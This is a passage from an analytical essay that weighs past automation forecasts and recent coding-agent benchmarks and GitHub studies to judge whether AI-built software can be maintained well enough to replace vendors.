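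Cheaper branches may not have been the main reason for the expansion. State governments and Congress were removing limits on where banks could operate, and a 1994 law let them open branches across state lines. Banks might have opened many of the new branches even without cash machines, so Bessen's figures don't show how many jobs the machines preserved.

Teller numbers did eventually fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 560,000 in 2010 and 364,000 in 2022, a drop of 35 percent. Customers had begun to bank on their phones, which removed many of the reasons to visit a branch, and banks were closing branches. The forecast looked wrong in 2010. By 2022 it looked right that teller jobs would decline, but wrong that the ATM would be the cause. Upkeep made little difference at either date.

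### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed. AI now reads some kinds of scan at least as well as radiologists do, but American hospitals wanted more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton spoke. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Deena Mousa, 2025) reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48 percent more than in 2015. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Steve Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016.

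Many radiologists did adopt the technology. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48 percent said they used AI, up from 20 percent in 2018. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Mousa gives several reasons why radiology jobs survived. Many AI tools detect only one or a few conditions, and they can do worse at hospitals whose scans differ from those used in training. Reading scans is also only part of the job. Radiologists in one study of three hospitals spent 36 percent of their time reading scans and much of the rest talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. When reading gets faster, doctors may order more scans, which gives radiologists more work.

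Radiology is also the clearest example, among the occupations people expected AI to replace, of customers needing somebody to answer for the result. Some malpractice insurers cover a reading only if a licensed doctor has reviewed it, so a hospital that let software work alone could have to pay for the software's mistakes. But the employment figures don't separate the effect of this need from those of rising demand and the tools' limits. The number of radiologists might also hold up for decades and then fall, as the number of tellers did.

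### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known forecast about jobs in general, estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne began by asking machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over completely. They then used a statistical model to relate those answers to nine characteristics of each job, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it required, and to calculate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70 percent.

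Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was an estimate of the share of jobs that computers could technically do. They did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many people took the figure as a prediction of job losses. The people who repeated the number were therefore more at fault than the researchers for overlooking the steps between capability and replacement.

Other economists objected to treating everyone in an occupation as doing the same job. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey that asked individual workers about their tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of the clerks surveyed could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. By this method, 9 percent of American workers were at high risk.

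The lower figure of 9 percent also depends on assumptions about what machines can do. Arntz and colleagues treated dealing with people as hard to automate, which was more reasonable in 2016 than it is now that chatbots handle many customer enquiries. Their criticism of averages still holds, but repeating the exercise today might produce a much higher figure.

US payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 156 million ten years later. Total employment is a weak test of the forecasts, because growth in some occupations can hide losses in others. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, Michael Handel (2022) examined individual occupations that others had named as vulnerable and found no general acceleration in job losses. However, his data mostly predate generative AI, and the second decade of Frey and Osborne's forecast lasts until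 2033.

### Typesetters and printers

Desktop publishing had opposite effects on two groups in the same industry, typesetters and designers. In 1985 Apple's LaserWriter printer and Aldus's PageMaker program let people compose a page on an office computer. Until then, a designer who wanted a brochure usually sent the text to a typesetting firm, which returned columns of type for somebody to paste onto a board. Designers could now set the type and lay out the page themselves.

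Typesetting almost disappeared as a separate trade. Computerised typesetting had already been reducing the work when the International Typographical Union, founded in 1852, merged into a larger union in 1987. Print shops did much better at first, because a customer with a finished page still needed somebody with a press, paper and a binding machine to make 5,000 copies.

A forecaster who asked only whether computers could compose a page would have correctly predicted that typesetters would lose their work, but might have wrongly predicted the same for printers. Teece's theory gives the correct answer in both cases, because software could do the task typesetters sold, but customers still needed the equipment printers owned. Printers later lost that protection when much advertising and reading moved online, and employment in American printing fell by about half in the two decades after 2000.

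### Forecasts that came true

After Sony demonstrated an electronic camera in 1981, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, led a study of the threat. He writes in *The Decision Loom* (2011) that the study concluded digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. The forecast was broadly right but too early, since film sales kept growing until about 2000 before they collapsed.

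Besides what the camera could do, Barabba's team considered the price of the equipment, the quality of the prints, and whether cameras, screens and printers would work together. That gave them a list of obstacles to watch, and digital photography took over once companies had removed those obstacles.

Printed encyclopaedias are a harder case for critics of replacement forecasts, because they needed a lot of upkeep and were replaced anyway. Editors had to revise thousands of articles as borders changed and scientists made discoveries. Encyclopaedia Britannica sold more than 100,000 sets in the United States in 1990, but then lost many customers to Microsoft's cheap Encarta discs. Both later lost out to Wikipedia, which volunteers maintain without pay, and Britannica announced in 2012 that it would stop printing sets. Coding agents could hurt software vendors in the same way if they made maintenance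 almost free.

Machines also replaced telephone operators, but very slowly. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied why AT&T took nearly a century to automate the connection of calls. Inventors had developed mechanical switches by the 1880s, when operators connected every call by hand. AT&T started installing them widely only in the late 1910s, because operators' work was tied to almost every other part of the business, including billing and the layout of the network. Even then, the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets until their cost fell.

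### How much upkeep explains

Scored side by side, the forecasts went wrong for different reasons:

| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Main thing the forecaster left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, 1982: applications without programmers | None firm | Users built a great deal, but professional developers multiplied | Growing demand for software |
| Tebbutt, 1981: The Last One could end human programming | None firm | The product had gone by 1999 | The tool's limits and the work of design |
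| A $4 billion market for expert systems | Not known | About a tenth of that | Upkeep, users' acceptance and the technology's limits |
| Cash machines will replace tellers | None | Little change for decades, then a 35% fall by 2022 | New branches, then mobile banking |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Five years, perhaps ten | More training places and higher pay by 2025 | Other tasks, demand and liability |
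| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs at high risk | Perhaps a decade or two | Employment rose in the first decade | Differences between jobs in the same occupation |
| Kodak, 1981: digital could replace film | About ten years | Correct, but about a decade late | How long the obstacles would last |

Upkeep is the main omission only in the forecasts about expert systems, and even there other omissions mattered. Adding support, responsibility and the other things around a product extends the explanation to radiologists and, for a time, print shops. But the broader explanation, like Teece's framework, is also easier to fit to any failure afterwards. Growing demand explains at least as many cases, and it is less reassuring for software vendors, because if AI makes software cheaper and people want much more of it, programmers may benefit while customers build the additional programs themselves.

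The forecasts that came true suggest a narrower rule. Replacement tended to succeed when the new product came with its own upkeep, as Wikipedia did, or removed the need for the old service, as digital cameras did for film processing. Where the surrounding work remained and nobody else could do it cheaply, the old supplier or occupation usually lasted longer. This rule would have helped a forecaster in 1985 distinguish the prospects of typesetters from those of printers, but not predict when the printers' protection would end.

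### The problem of selective examples

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People who doubt that AI will replace something cite bank tellers and radiologists, while people who expect replacement cite Kodak. Failed predictions also make better stories. A columnist can write an article about The Last One, but hardly anybody writes about the correct prediction that word processors would reduce the need for typists.

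Complete lists are a better guide than anecdotes. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen checked which of the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census had since disappeared. He attributed only one disappearance, that of lift operators, mainly to automation. But an occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the census. Bessen also put telegraph operators in a different category because their technology had become obsolete, which would still have hurt a company that sold telegrams.

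In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) checked a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Judges rated about 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. The record in computing gives no reason to dismiss forecasts of AI's capabilities. But Kahn and Wiener were mostly predicting what technology would be able to do, so their record doesn't test the claim that existing suppliers will lose their customers.

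### Whether today's AI is different

Coding agents don't have the weaknesses that made The Last One fail. That program generator offered a fixed set of menus and wrote a few kinds of short programs. An agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, and the best models now pass most of the functional tests when asked to build a complete web application. Anyone who expects agents to fail because earlier program generators did has to explain why agents' much greater capability makes no difference.

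Agents are also more useful for maintenance. The Last One could update programs it had generated, but not a company's older programs. An agent can read and alter code whoever wrote it. XCON's staff had to find out what had changed in a product and then write the rules by hand, whereas an agent can draft the changes from an engineering document or a new tax table.

Some of the old difficulties remain: companies change their products, governments change their rules, and somebody has to decide what a program should do when two requirements conflict. People also said "this time is different" about fourth-generation languages and the tools that followed them, so the claim alone is weak evidence.

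A better test might resemble the work of maintaining XCON. An agent doing that work would have had to make about twelve rule changes a day for years without breaking the rules that already worked. It would also have had to keep the system easy enough to change the following year, which Digital's own staff were finding increasingly difficult by 1987.

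## Experiments and benchmarks on whether AI can maintain software

Testing AI for as long as XCON was maintained would take years, so researchers use shorter tests. Some give a coding agent an empty folder and a description of a program to build. Others take the history of a real software project and have the agent make a series of changes that the developers made, each on top of the last. Agents are much better at building a small program than at keeping one working through many changes, but they are improving quickly at both.

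### Small applications and large systems

The top score on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building small web applications, has risen again since October. On 11 November 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 93.8 percent, at an average of 40 minutes and $22 per application. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 87.7 percent at a cost of 58 cents per application. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, score 25 and 14 percent on the same tests. *Vibe Code Bench*, a spring 2026 conference paper by Tran, Nashold and colleagues, reported a top score of 58 percent.

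These are modest programs, each specified in less than a page. One is a site where people post short messages to their followers. Even the leading model produces a few applications that fail many of their tests.

Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *SaaSBench*, set a much harder building task. They chose 30 kinds of business system, wrote requirements averaging 4,363 lines for each, and asked agents to build and launch the whole thing, including the database, the screens and the rules about who may see what. Their 5,370 checks depend on one another. If nobody can log in, for example, the checks that need a login don't run. They tested eight models in two agent programs, OpenHands and Claude Code, which let a model edit files and run commands. The scores are percentages:

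| Model | OpenHands, all systems | Claude Code, all systems | OpenHands, commerce and finance | Claude Code, commerce and finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.0 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
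| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 4.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Most attempts failed early. Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the systems that two of the agents built. In 63.5 percent of cases, the system never ran stably, and in another 32.1 percent, it opened but lacked major pieces. Only 3.8 percent got far enough for incomplete business rules to become the main problem.

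Using the same agent program, OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71 percent on Vibe Code Bench and 18 percent on SaaSBench. A good result on a one-page specification is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a company-wide finance system. But the models tested date from the spring of 2026, and by November Opus 4.7 had fallen to 51st place on Vals AI's list. The best agents would probably do much better on SaaSBench now.

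In *Vibench*, nine AI models did better at adding a feature to a stable program than at building a program from scratch. Seven of them did worse when the program they extended was their own earlier work.

### Twenty changes in a row

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows programs for longer, using 100 stretches of development from real Python projects, averaging 233 days and 71 sets of changes. One agent, the architect, looks at which tests the program fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, then changes the code. They repeat this up to 20 times, trying to match what the developers eventually produced.

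The score gives more weight to later rounds:

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{i} a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{i}}$$

Here *a* is the progress made by round *i*. It is 1 if the program passes every test the developers' version passes, 0 if the agents have made no progress, and negative if they have made the program worse. When γ is above 1, an agent loses more if the program deteriorates late. As Chen and colleagues raised γ, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the ranking and the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

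A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, and only two Claude Opus models completed more than half. The rules probably increased the number of regressions, because the programmer agent could not run the tests before submitting its work. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the models released in 2026 made the largest gains.

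In November 2026, two Amazon researchers published a larger test with more recent models, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 open-source projects. Each request opens a new conversation, so the agent doesn't remember the earlier ones. It has to build on the code left from earlier requests without being told whether that code is correct. The agents completed about 95 percent of requests when given each one separately with correct starting code, but they finished only 51 percent of the chains with everything working.

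Much of that drop is simple compounding. If an agent gets each request right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting *n* requests right in a row is

$$P = p^{n}$$

With *p* at 0.95 and *n* at 20, the chance of completing a chain without a mistake is about 36 percent. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents completed 39 percent of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. In the other chains that ended well, the agents made mistakes but later fixed them. To complete 90 percent of chains without a mistake, an agent would need to be right 99.5 percent of the time.

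At XCON's pace of about 3,100 altered rules a year, a 5 percent failure rate would mean about 155 faulty changes annually, and 0.5 percent would mean about 15. Digital's staff also made mistakes, but none of these benchmarks measures how often human programmers would fail under the same conditions. The developers' own changes pass every test because the researchers excluded projects where they didn't.

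Mistakes also cause further mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, a request failed about twice as often if it started from broken code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger effect when agents extended a single feature in 2 to 10 stages, each typically adding hundreds of lines of code. Agents got the new behaviour working in 70 percent of stages that followed a success and in 23 percent of those that followed a failure. After a failed stage, they overlooked the earlier error about 95 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, passed 84 percent of first stages but completed only 49 percent of whole features.

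### Unnoticed errors matter more than messy code

Technical debt and undetected errors already in the program are two possible reasons why agents struggle with their own earlier work. Technical debt means shortcuts in code that make later changes slower, costlier or riskier even though the program works. A firm could catch more of the errors by checking more carefully, but technical debt would keep raising its maintenance costs.

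In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on the developers' earlier code and once on the agent's own. The agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. The gap grew to 14 points when the program also had to pass all the earlier tests, but it disappeared where the agent's earlier code had passed its tests.

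Cuadron and Gupta found almost the same result with a different study design. Agents did about one percentage point worse on agent-written code than on human-written code when both had passed every test.

Some of Chen and colleagues' results point the other way. They scored the agents' successful code on an automated index of maintainability, which penalises complicated logic, and all 20 models did worse than the human developers. Fifteen of the 20 did better than the developers on superficial qualities such as naming and line length. Testing what happens when somebody changes the code gives better evidence than an index. However, three changes, or even twenty, may be too few for technical debt to show, since XCON's rules took years to become difficult to maintain.

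Cuadron and Gupta found that better checking helps, as expected if unnoticed errors are the main problem. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one attempt at a repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. Telling the agent which test had failed helped more than repeating that verification had failed. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked.

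Other AI models were poor substitutes for this outside check. They were right 53 percent of the time when judging whether a finished piece of code was correct. The lenient models accepted at least 77 percent of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected about half of the correct code.

A firm with a home-made payroll program needs somebody to notice when an answer is wrong. A clerk will see that a payslip is blank, but may not see that the program has rounded a pension deduction the wrong way. A vendor with 1,000 customers needs only one of them to report the error, and can then fix it for everyone. The vendor keeps this advantage even if its code is easy to copy. The firm can partly make up for it by running each new version on last month's payroll and looking for differences. This would catch most accidental changes, but not a misreading of a new tax rule.

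### Trials with human programmers

Many firms will have people maintain code that AI helped to write. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can do this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

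Borg and colleagues found that the second group of developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whichever kind of program they received, and neither difference was significant.

That is reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase and got 75. They calculated that a sample of that size had a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many had to estimate their own working time. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when AI assistants mostly suggested code to a programmer who stayed in charge. A developer who inherits a program that an agent wrote alone might have more trouble, since there may be no colleague who understands it.

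In the first phase, the median completion time was about 31 percent lower for developers who used AI. They had chosen to use it, so this comparison is weaker than the one in the second phase, which used random assignment.

METR, which also calculates the time horizons, got a very different result on speed in 2025. Malo and colleagues recount that, in METR's randomised trial, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. People still cite the trial against claims about AI and programming, but it is now mainly of historical interest, because even models released later in 2025 score far below today's on tests such as Vibe Code Bench.

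METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) has since examined the quality of what agents produce. Four maintainers from three open-source projects, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI agents by the maintainers' standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. The grading uses hidden tests and criteria written by a maintainer to check whether the fix works, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 percent on it, the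 highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

A firm that maintains a small tool for its own staff may not care about a project's conventions, but it should care more if it expects the tool to last ten years.

### How fast agents are improving

Three successive Claude Opus models, released within four months of each other in 2026, have scores for both building and maintaining:

| Model | Released | Vibe Code Bench | Chains finished with everything working | Chains finished without an error on the way |
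|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 82.7% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 90.3% | 66.7% | 55.8% |

The share of Cuadron and Gupta's chains that the newest Opus model failed to finish fell from 61 percent in May to 33 percent in September. In May, a critic could correctly have said that the newest Opus model would usually leave a program broken after twenty unsupervised changes, but this was no longer true by September.

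The technical part of the upkeep argument is therefore weakening within months. Anyone who relies on it should name the model and its release date. Progress has been somewhat uneven, since most of the gain on the chains came with Opus 5 and its successor added only five points. The best agents still fail about half the time on the larger features in *FeatureArc* or when judged by a maintainer's standard.

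The agents in these results also worked alone. A firm where one employee tries out each change before asking for the next should do better than the agents in the table. Benchmark scores can't be converted into maintenance costs, but in the earlier five-year example, a 31 percent fall in upkeep costs was enough to make building the cheaper choice.

### What the tests leave out

The tests of successive changes mostly leave out the work of adapting a program when the software around it changes, which took nearly a quarter of maintenance effort in Lientz and Swanson's survey. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose periods in which a project's dependencies, the outside code it relies on, stayed the same. Cuadron and Gupta froze the dependencies too. This makes the results repeatable, but no agent had to deal with anything like the PHP emergency.

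The agents also received unusually clear instructions. Pan and colleagues had two outside reviewers confirm that every hidden test checked something the instruction required. Cuadron and Gupta had three AI models check each specification against its tests, and rewrote the specification until it passed all three checks. A payroll department that wants overtime "handled properly" is not giving instructions that precise, and two managers may want different things.

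These programs also had no users. The agents received twenty requests in a sealed container, where they didn't have to cope with a growing database, attackers or payday. An agent that passes every test might still fail to notice a full disk at 3 a.m.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 routine administrative tasks, such as finding and updating records, on three existing business platforms. Agents that wrote their own commands succeeded on 73 to 79 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, at an average cost of 9 cents to $1.22 per task. Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow, whose product was one of the three. Cheaper administration helps a firm that builds its own software, but it also makes a subscription cheaper to manage, so it doesn't clearly favour building or subscribing.

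Coding benchmarks do not test whether AI can handle customer support, such as a call from a payroll clerk whose bank has rejected a file. AI may well be able to handle that call, but finding out would take an experiment with real customers that records whether their problems were solved.

Legal responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes doesn't depend on its test scores. Better agents could still make that responsibility cheaper to bear, because an insurer or AI developer that accepted liability would have less to lose.

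## What public code shows about AI-built software

Many developers keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores every change to a project, often publicly. Unlike benchmark programs, many of these projects have real users, and people have to agree on what goes into them. Researchers have used these records to study how much AI increases developers' output, how much of that output reaches users, and whether problems stay in the code.

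### More code, a few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on assigned tasks unsupervised. The tools were GitHub Copilot, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and some of the data came from Microsoft's internal records.

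Developers may start using an AI tool just when they have a lot of work to do, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. Fewer people had AI tools then, so the comparison group contained fewer people whose AI use went undetected. Other changes between the two years could still have affected the results, so as a check they ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

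A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to about 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The gains were much smaller for work closer to the user:

| What developers produced | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
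| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A 30 percent increase in releases is still large, but judging the effect of AI by the amount of code would greatly overestimate it. Some of the extra lines may exist only because agents use more code than a person would for the same feature.

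### The weak-link idea

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an idea from the economists Michael Kremer and Charles Jones. When a product needs several steps that depend on each other, the slowest or least reliable step limits the result. Economists call this the weak-link idea, or the O-ring idea after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If an agent writes ten changes to a payroll program in a day, but the only employee who understands payroll can check two, the firm gets two usable changes.

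The severity of the limit depends on how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. At very high values, either input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which is close to the shoe example.

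A simplified version of their model has one step, with equal weights chosen here for illustration:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

*Y* is finished output, *X* is the code that AI produces, *H* is human effort, and σ is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41 percent, with no upper limit as code increases further.

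The estimate is based on how quickly the gains shrank between code and releases, so it describes projects in which people still did most of the checking. It would no longer apply if agents could review code and launch products by themselves. AI models were poor at judging finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's tests, but they may get better at it, as they have at writing code.

Releases include both first versions and updates to existing programs, so the delays may affect upkeep too, but the figures don't separate the two. They do support a broader criticism of the forecasts, that producing code is only part of producing software. A firm that builds a tool for its own staff can skip some steps, such as a public release, but it still needs somebody to check the program.

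### New apps without more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for free software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores, more mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge.

Total use of the new apps did not rise in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues measured use by the ratings or downloads each app received in its first three months. A larger share of new apps also failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't separate these explanations.

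This is mildly reassuring for software vendors worried about start-ups that copy their products with AI, because a start-up has to find customers, and distribution is one of the complementary assets in Teece's theory. It is much weaker evidence about customers who build their own software, because a tool made for one department needs no users outside it.

### Problems that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits written by five AI assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 GitHub projects. They found the projects mainly through activity between January 2024 and March 2026. For each commit, they ran automatic code checkers on the affected files before and after the change, and attributed a new warning to the AI if it appeared on a line the AI had altered. They then looked for the same problem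 in the project's latest version.

Liu and colleagues found that between 7.5 and 14.8 percent of commits introduced at least one problem, depending on the AI assistant. They found 484,366 problems in all, so the commits that introduced any must have introduced more than ten each on average. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7 percent remained in the latest version of the code.

About 89 percent of the problems were "code smells", meaning code that works but may be harder to maintain. The other 11 percent, roughly 52,000 problems, affected how a program behaved or how secure it was. The experiments with successive changes suggest that undetected errors do more harm than messy code, which would make this smaller group more worrying.

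In an Intel project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. In another project, Copilot wrote a command that could have let an attacker run code. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed the command.

The survival figure is hard to interpret. Developers had little time to fix a problem introduced the week before the last check, and a problem may have disappeared because somebody deleted the whole feature rather than fixed the problem. All the commits come from AI, so the figures don't show whether people would have left fewer problems. Still, developers accept flawed AI code into established projects and leave some of it there.

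### More checking for experienced developers

Some of the work created by AI-written code falls on people who didn't write it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after the preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. Because the preview officially supported only some programming languages, they compared changes in projects that mainly used those languages with changes in projects that used others.

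The supported projects produced more code, but contributors had to revise their proposed changes 2.4 percent more before the projects accepted them. The least active contributors made 43.5 percent more commits. The core developers, who know a project best, reviewed 6.5 percent more code and made 19 percent fewer commits.

The study's title treats fewer commits as lower productivity, which is debatable because reviewing other people's work is also productive. The 2021 version of Copilot was an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The shift toward review is probably more lasting. If a firm lets every department build its own tools, the few employees who can judge code may spend much of their time checking those tools.

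Hao He and colleagues (2026) studied 807 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In Liu and colleagues' summary, the projects sped up for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. Cursor offers models from several companies, so the result isn't about any single model, and the models were older than the ones that now lead the benchmarks. The researchers relied on signs that a project had adopted Cursor, so they couldn't tell from those signs which lines the AI wrote.

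Lehman's laws would predict growing complexity, but that complexity is only a warning sign of harder maintenance. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) contrast the extra rework that Xu and colleagues found with a trial in which Borg and colleagues detected no significant effect on later maintenance. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how a team works.

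Jahan and colleagues also surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026. About 69 percent agreed that AI's solutions may damage a system's long-term structure, and 73 percent agreed that AI may harm collaboration, learning or skill development. Nearly 90 percent said they regularly checked AI-written code, more often by reading it than by running automated tests. Some had used AI to tidy up old code, so the tools were removing technical debt as well as adding it. The participants were volunteers, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than measuring their code.

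### Counting AI's share

Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87 percent of them, but its share of all AI use may differ because developers can leave the credit out and many tools add none. The count can also be too high in places because copies of a project repeat its commits.

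More people are also publishing packages, which are pieces of code that other programmers can install. The number of new packages on crates.io, the main library for the Rust language, grew by 19 percent a year between the release of ChatGPT and February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code. It then grew by 123 percent a year. Growth on PyPI, the equivalent for Python, went from 1 percent to 23 percent a year.

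The timing suggests that agents contributed but doesn't prove it. PyPI was growing by 26 percent a year before ChatGPT, so its recent growth is only a return to that pace. When Malo and colleagues tried different dates for the change in growth, the best fit was August 2024, half a year before the preview. Spam, new rules at the libraries, interest rates and changes in American tax law could also have affected the numbers.

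More projects now target commercial products too. The share of new GitHub projects described as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 per 100,000 in 2022 to 11.9 per 100,000 in the latest twelve months. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, and found up to 575 open-source projects that might replace them. About two-thirds of the 575 existed before February 2025, so these companies went on selling their products for years while free substitutes were available.

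Agents may have made a bigger difference for small tools. All six candidates to replace the screen recorder Screen Studio appeared after February 2025. Building such a tool has become easy, but someone still has to maintain it. In a smaller sample, the newer alternatives had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those started before ChatGPT. The older projects have had more time to attract contributors, so part of that gap may close.

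### The Craft suite

The most ambitious public attempt to copy commercial software with AI began on 30 September 2026. Within eight days, ArtCraft's developers, who also make an AI image and video app, had opened 12 projects under the name Crafting Apps, aimed at products from Adobe, Microsoft, Autodesk and Avid.

By 12 October the suite had 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits, according to Malo and colleagues. At least 61 percent of the commits credited an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5. Instructions in each project told agents to work independently and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. Some of the code was older than the public projects, so the developers may have spent more than 12 days on the suite.

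Even so, the suite grew by an average of up to 220,000 lines a day, far more than its developers could have read. They had agents write tests as well, and the code contained 30,928 test functions. The projects rated their own readiness for real work:

| Application | Product it copies | Lines of code | Automated runs that succeeded | Self-rated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorCraft | Adobe Illustrator | 371,000 | 87% | 62% |
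| LightCraft | Adobe Lightroom | 209,000 | 59% | 61% |
| WordCraft | Microsoft Word | 155,000 | 70% | 60% |
| FilmCraft | Adobe Premiere Pro | 372,000 | 68% | 56% |
| DeckCraft | Microsoft PowerPoint | 111,000 | 76% | 55% |
| GridCraft | Microsoft Excel | 114,000 | 47% | 50% |
| PdfCraft | Adobe Acrobat Pro | 195,000 | 48% | 49% |
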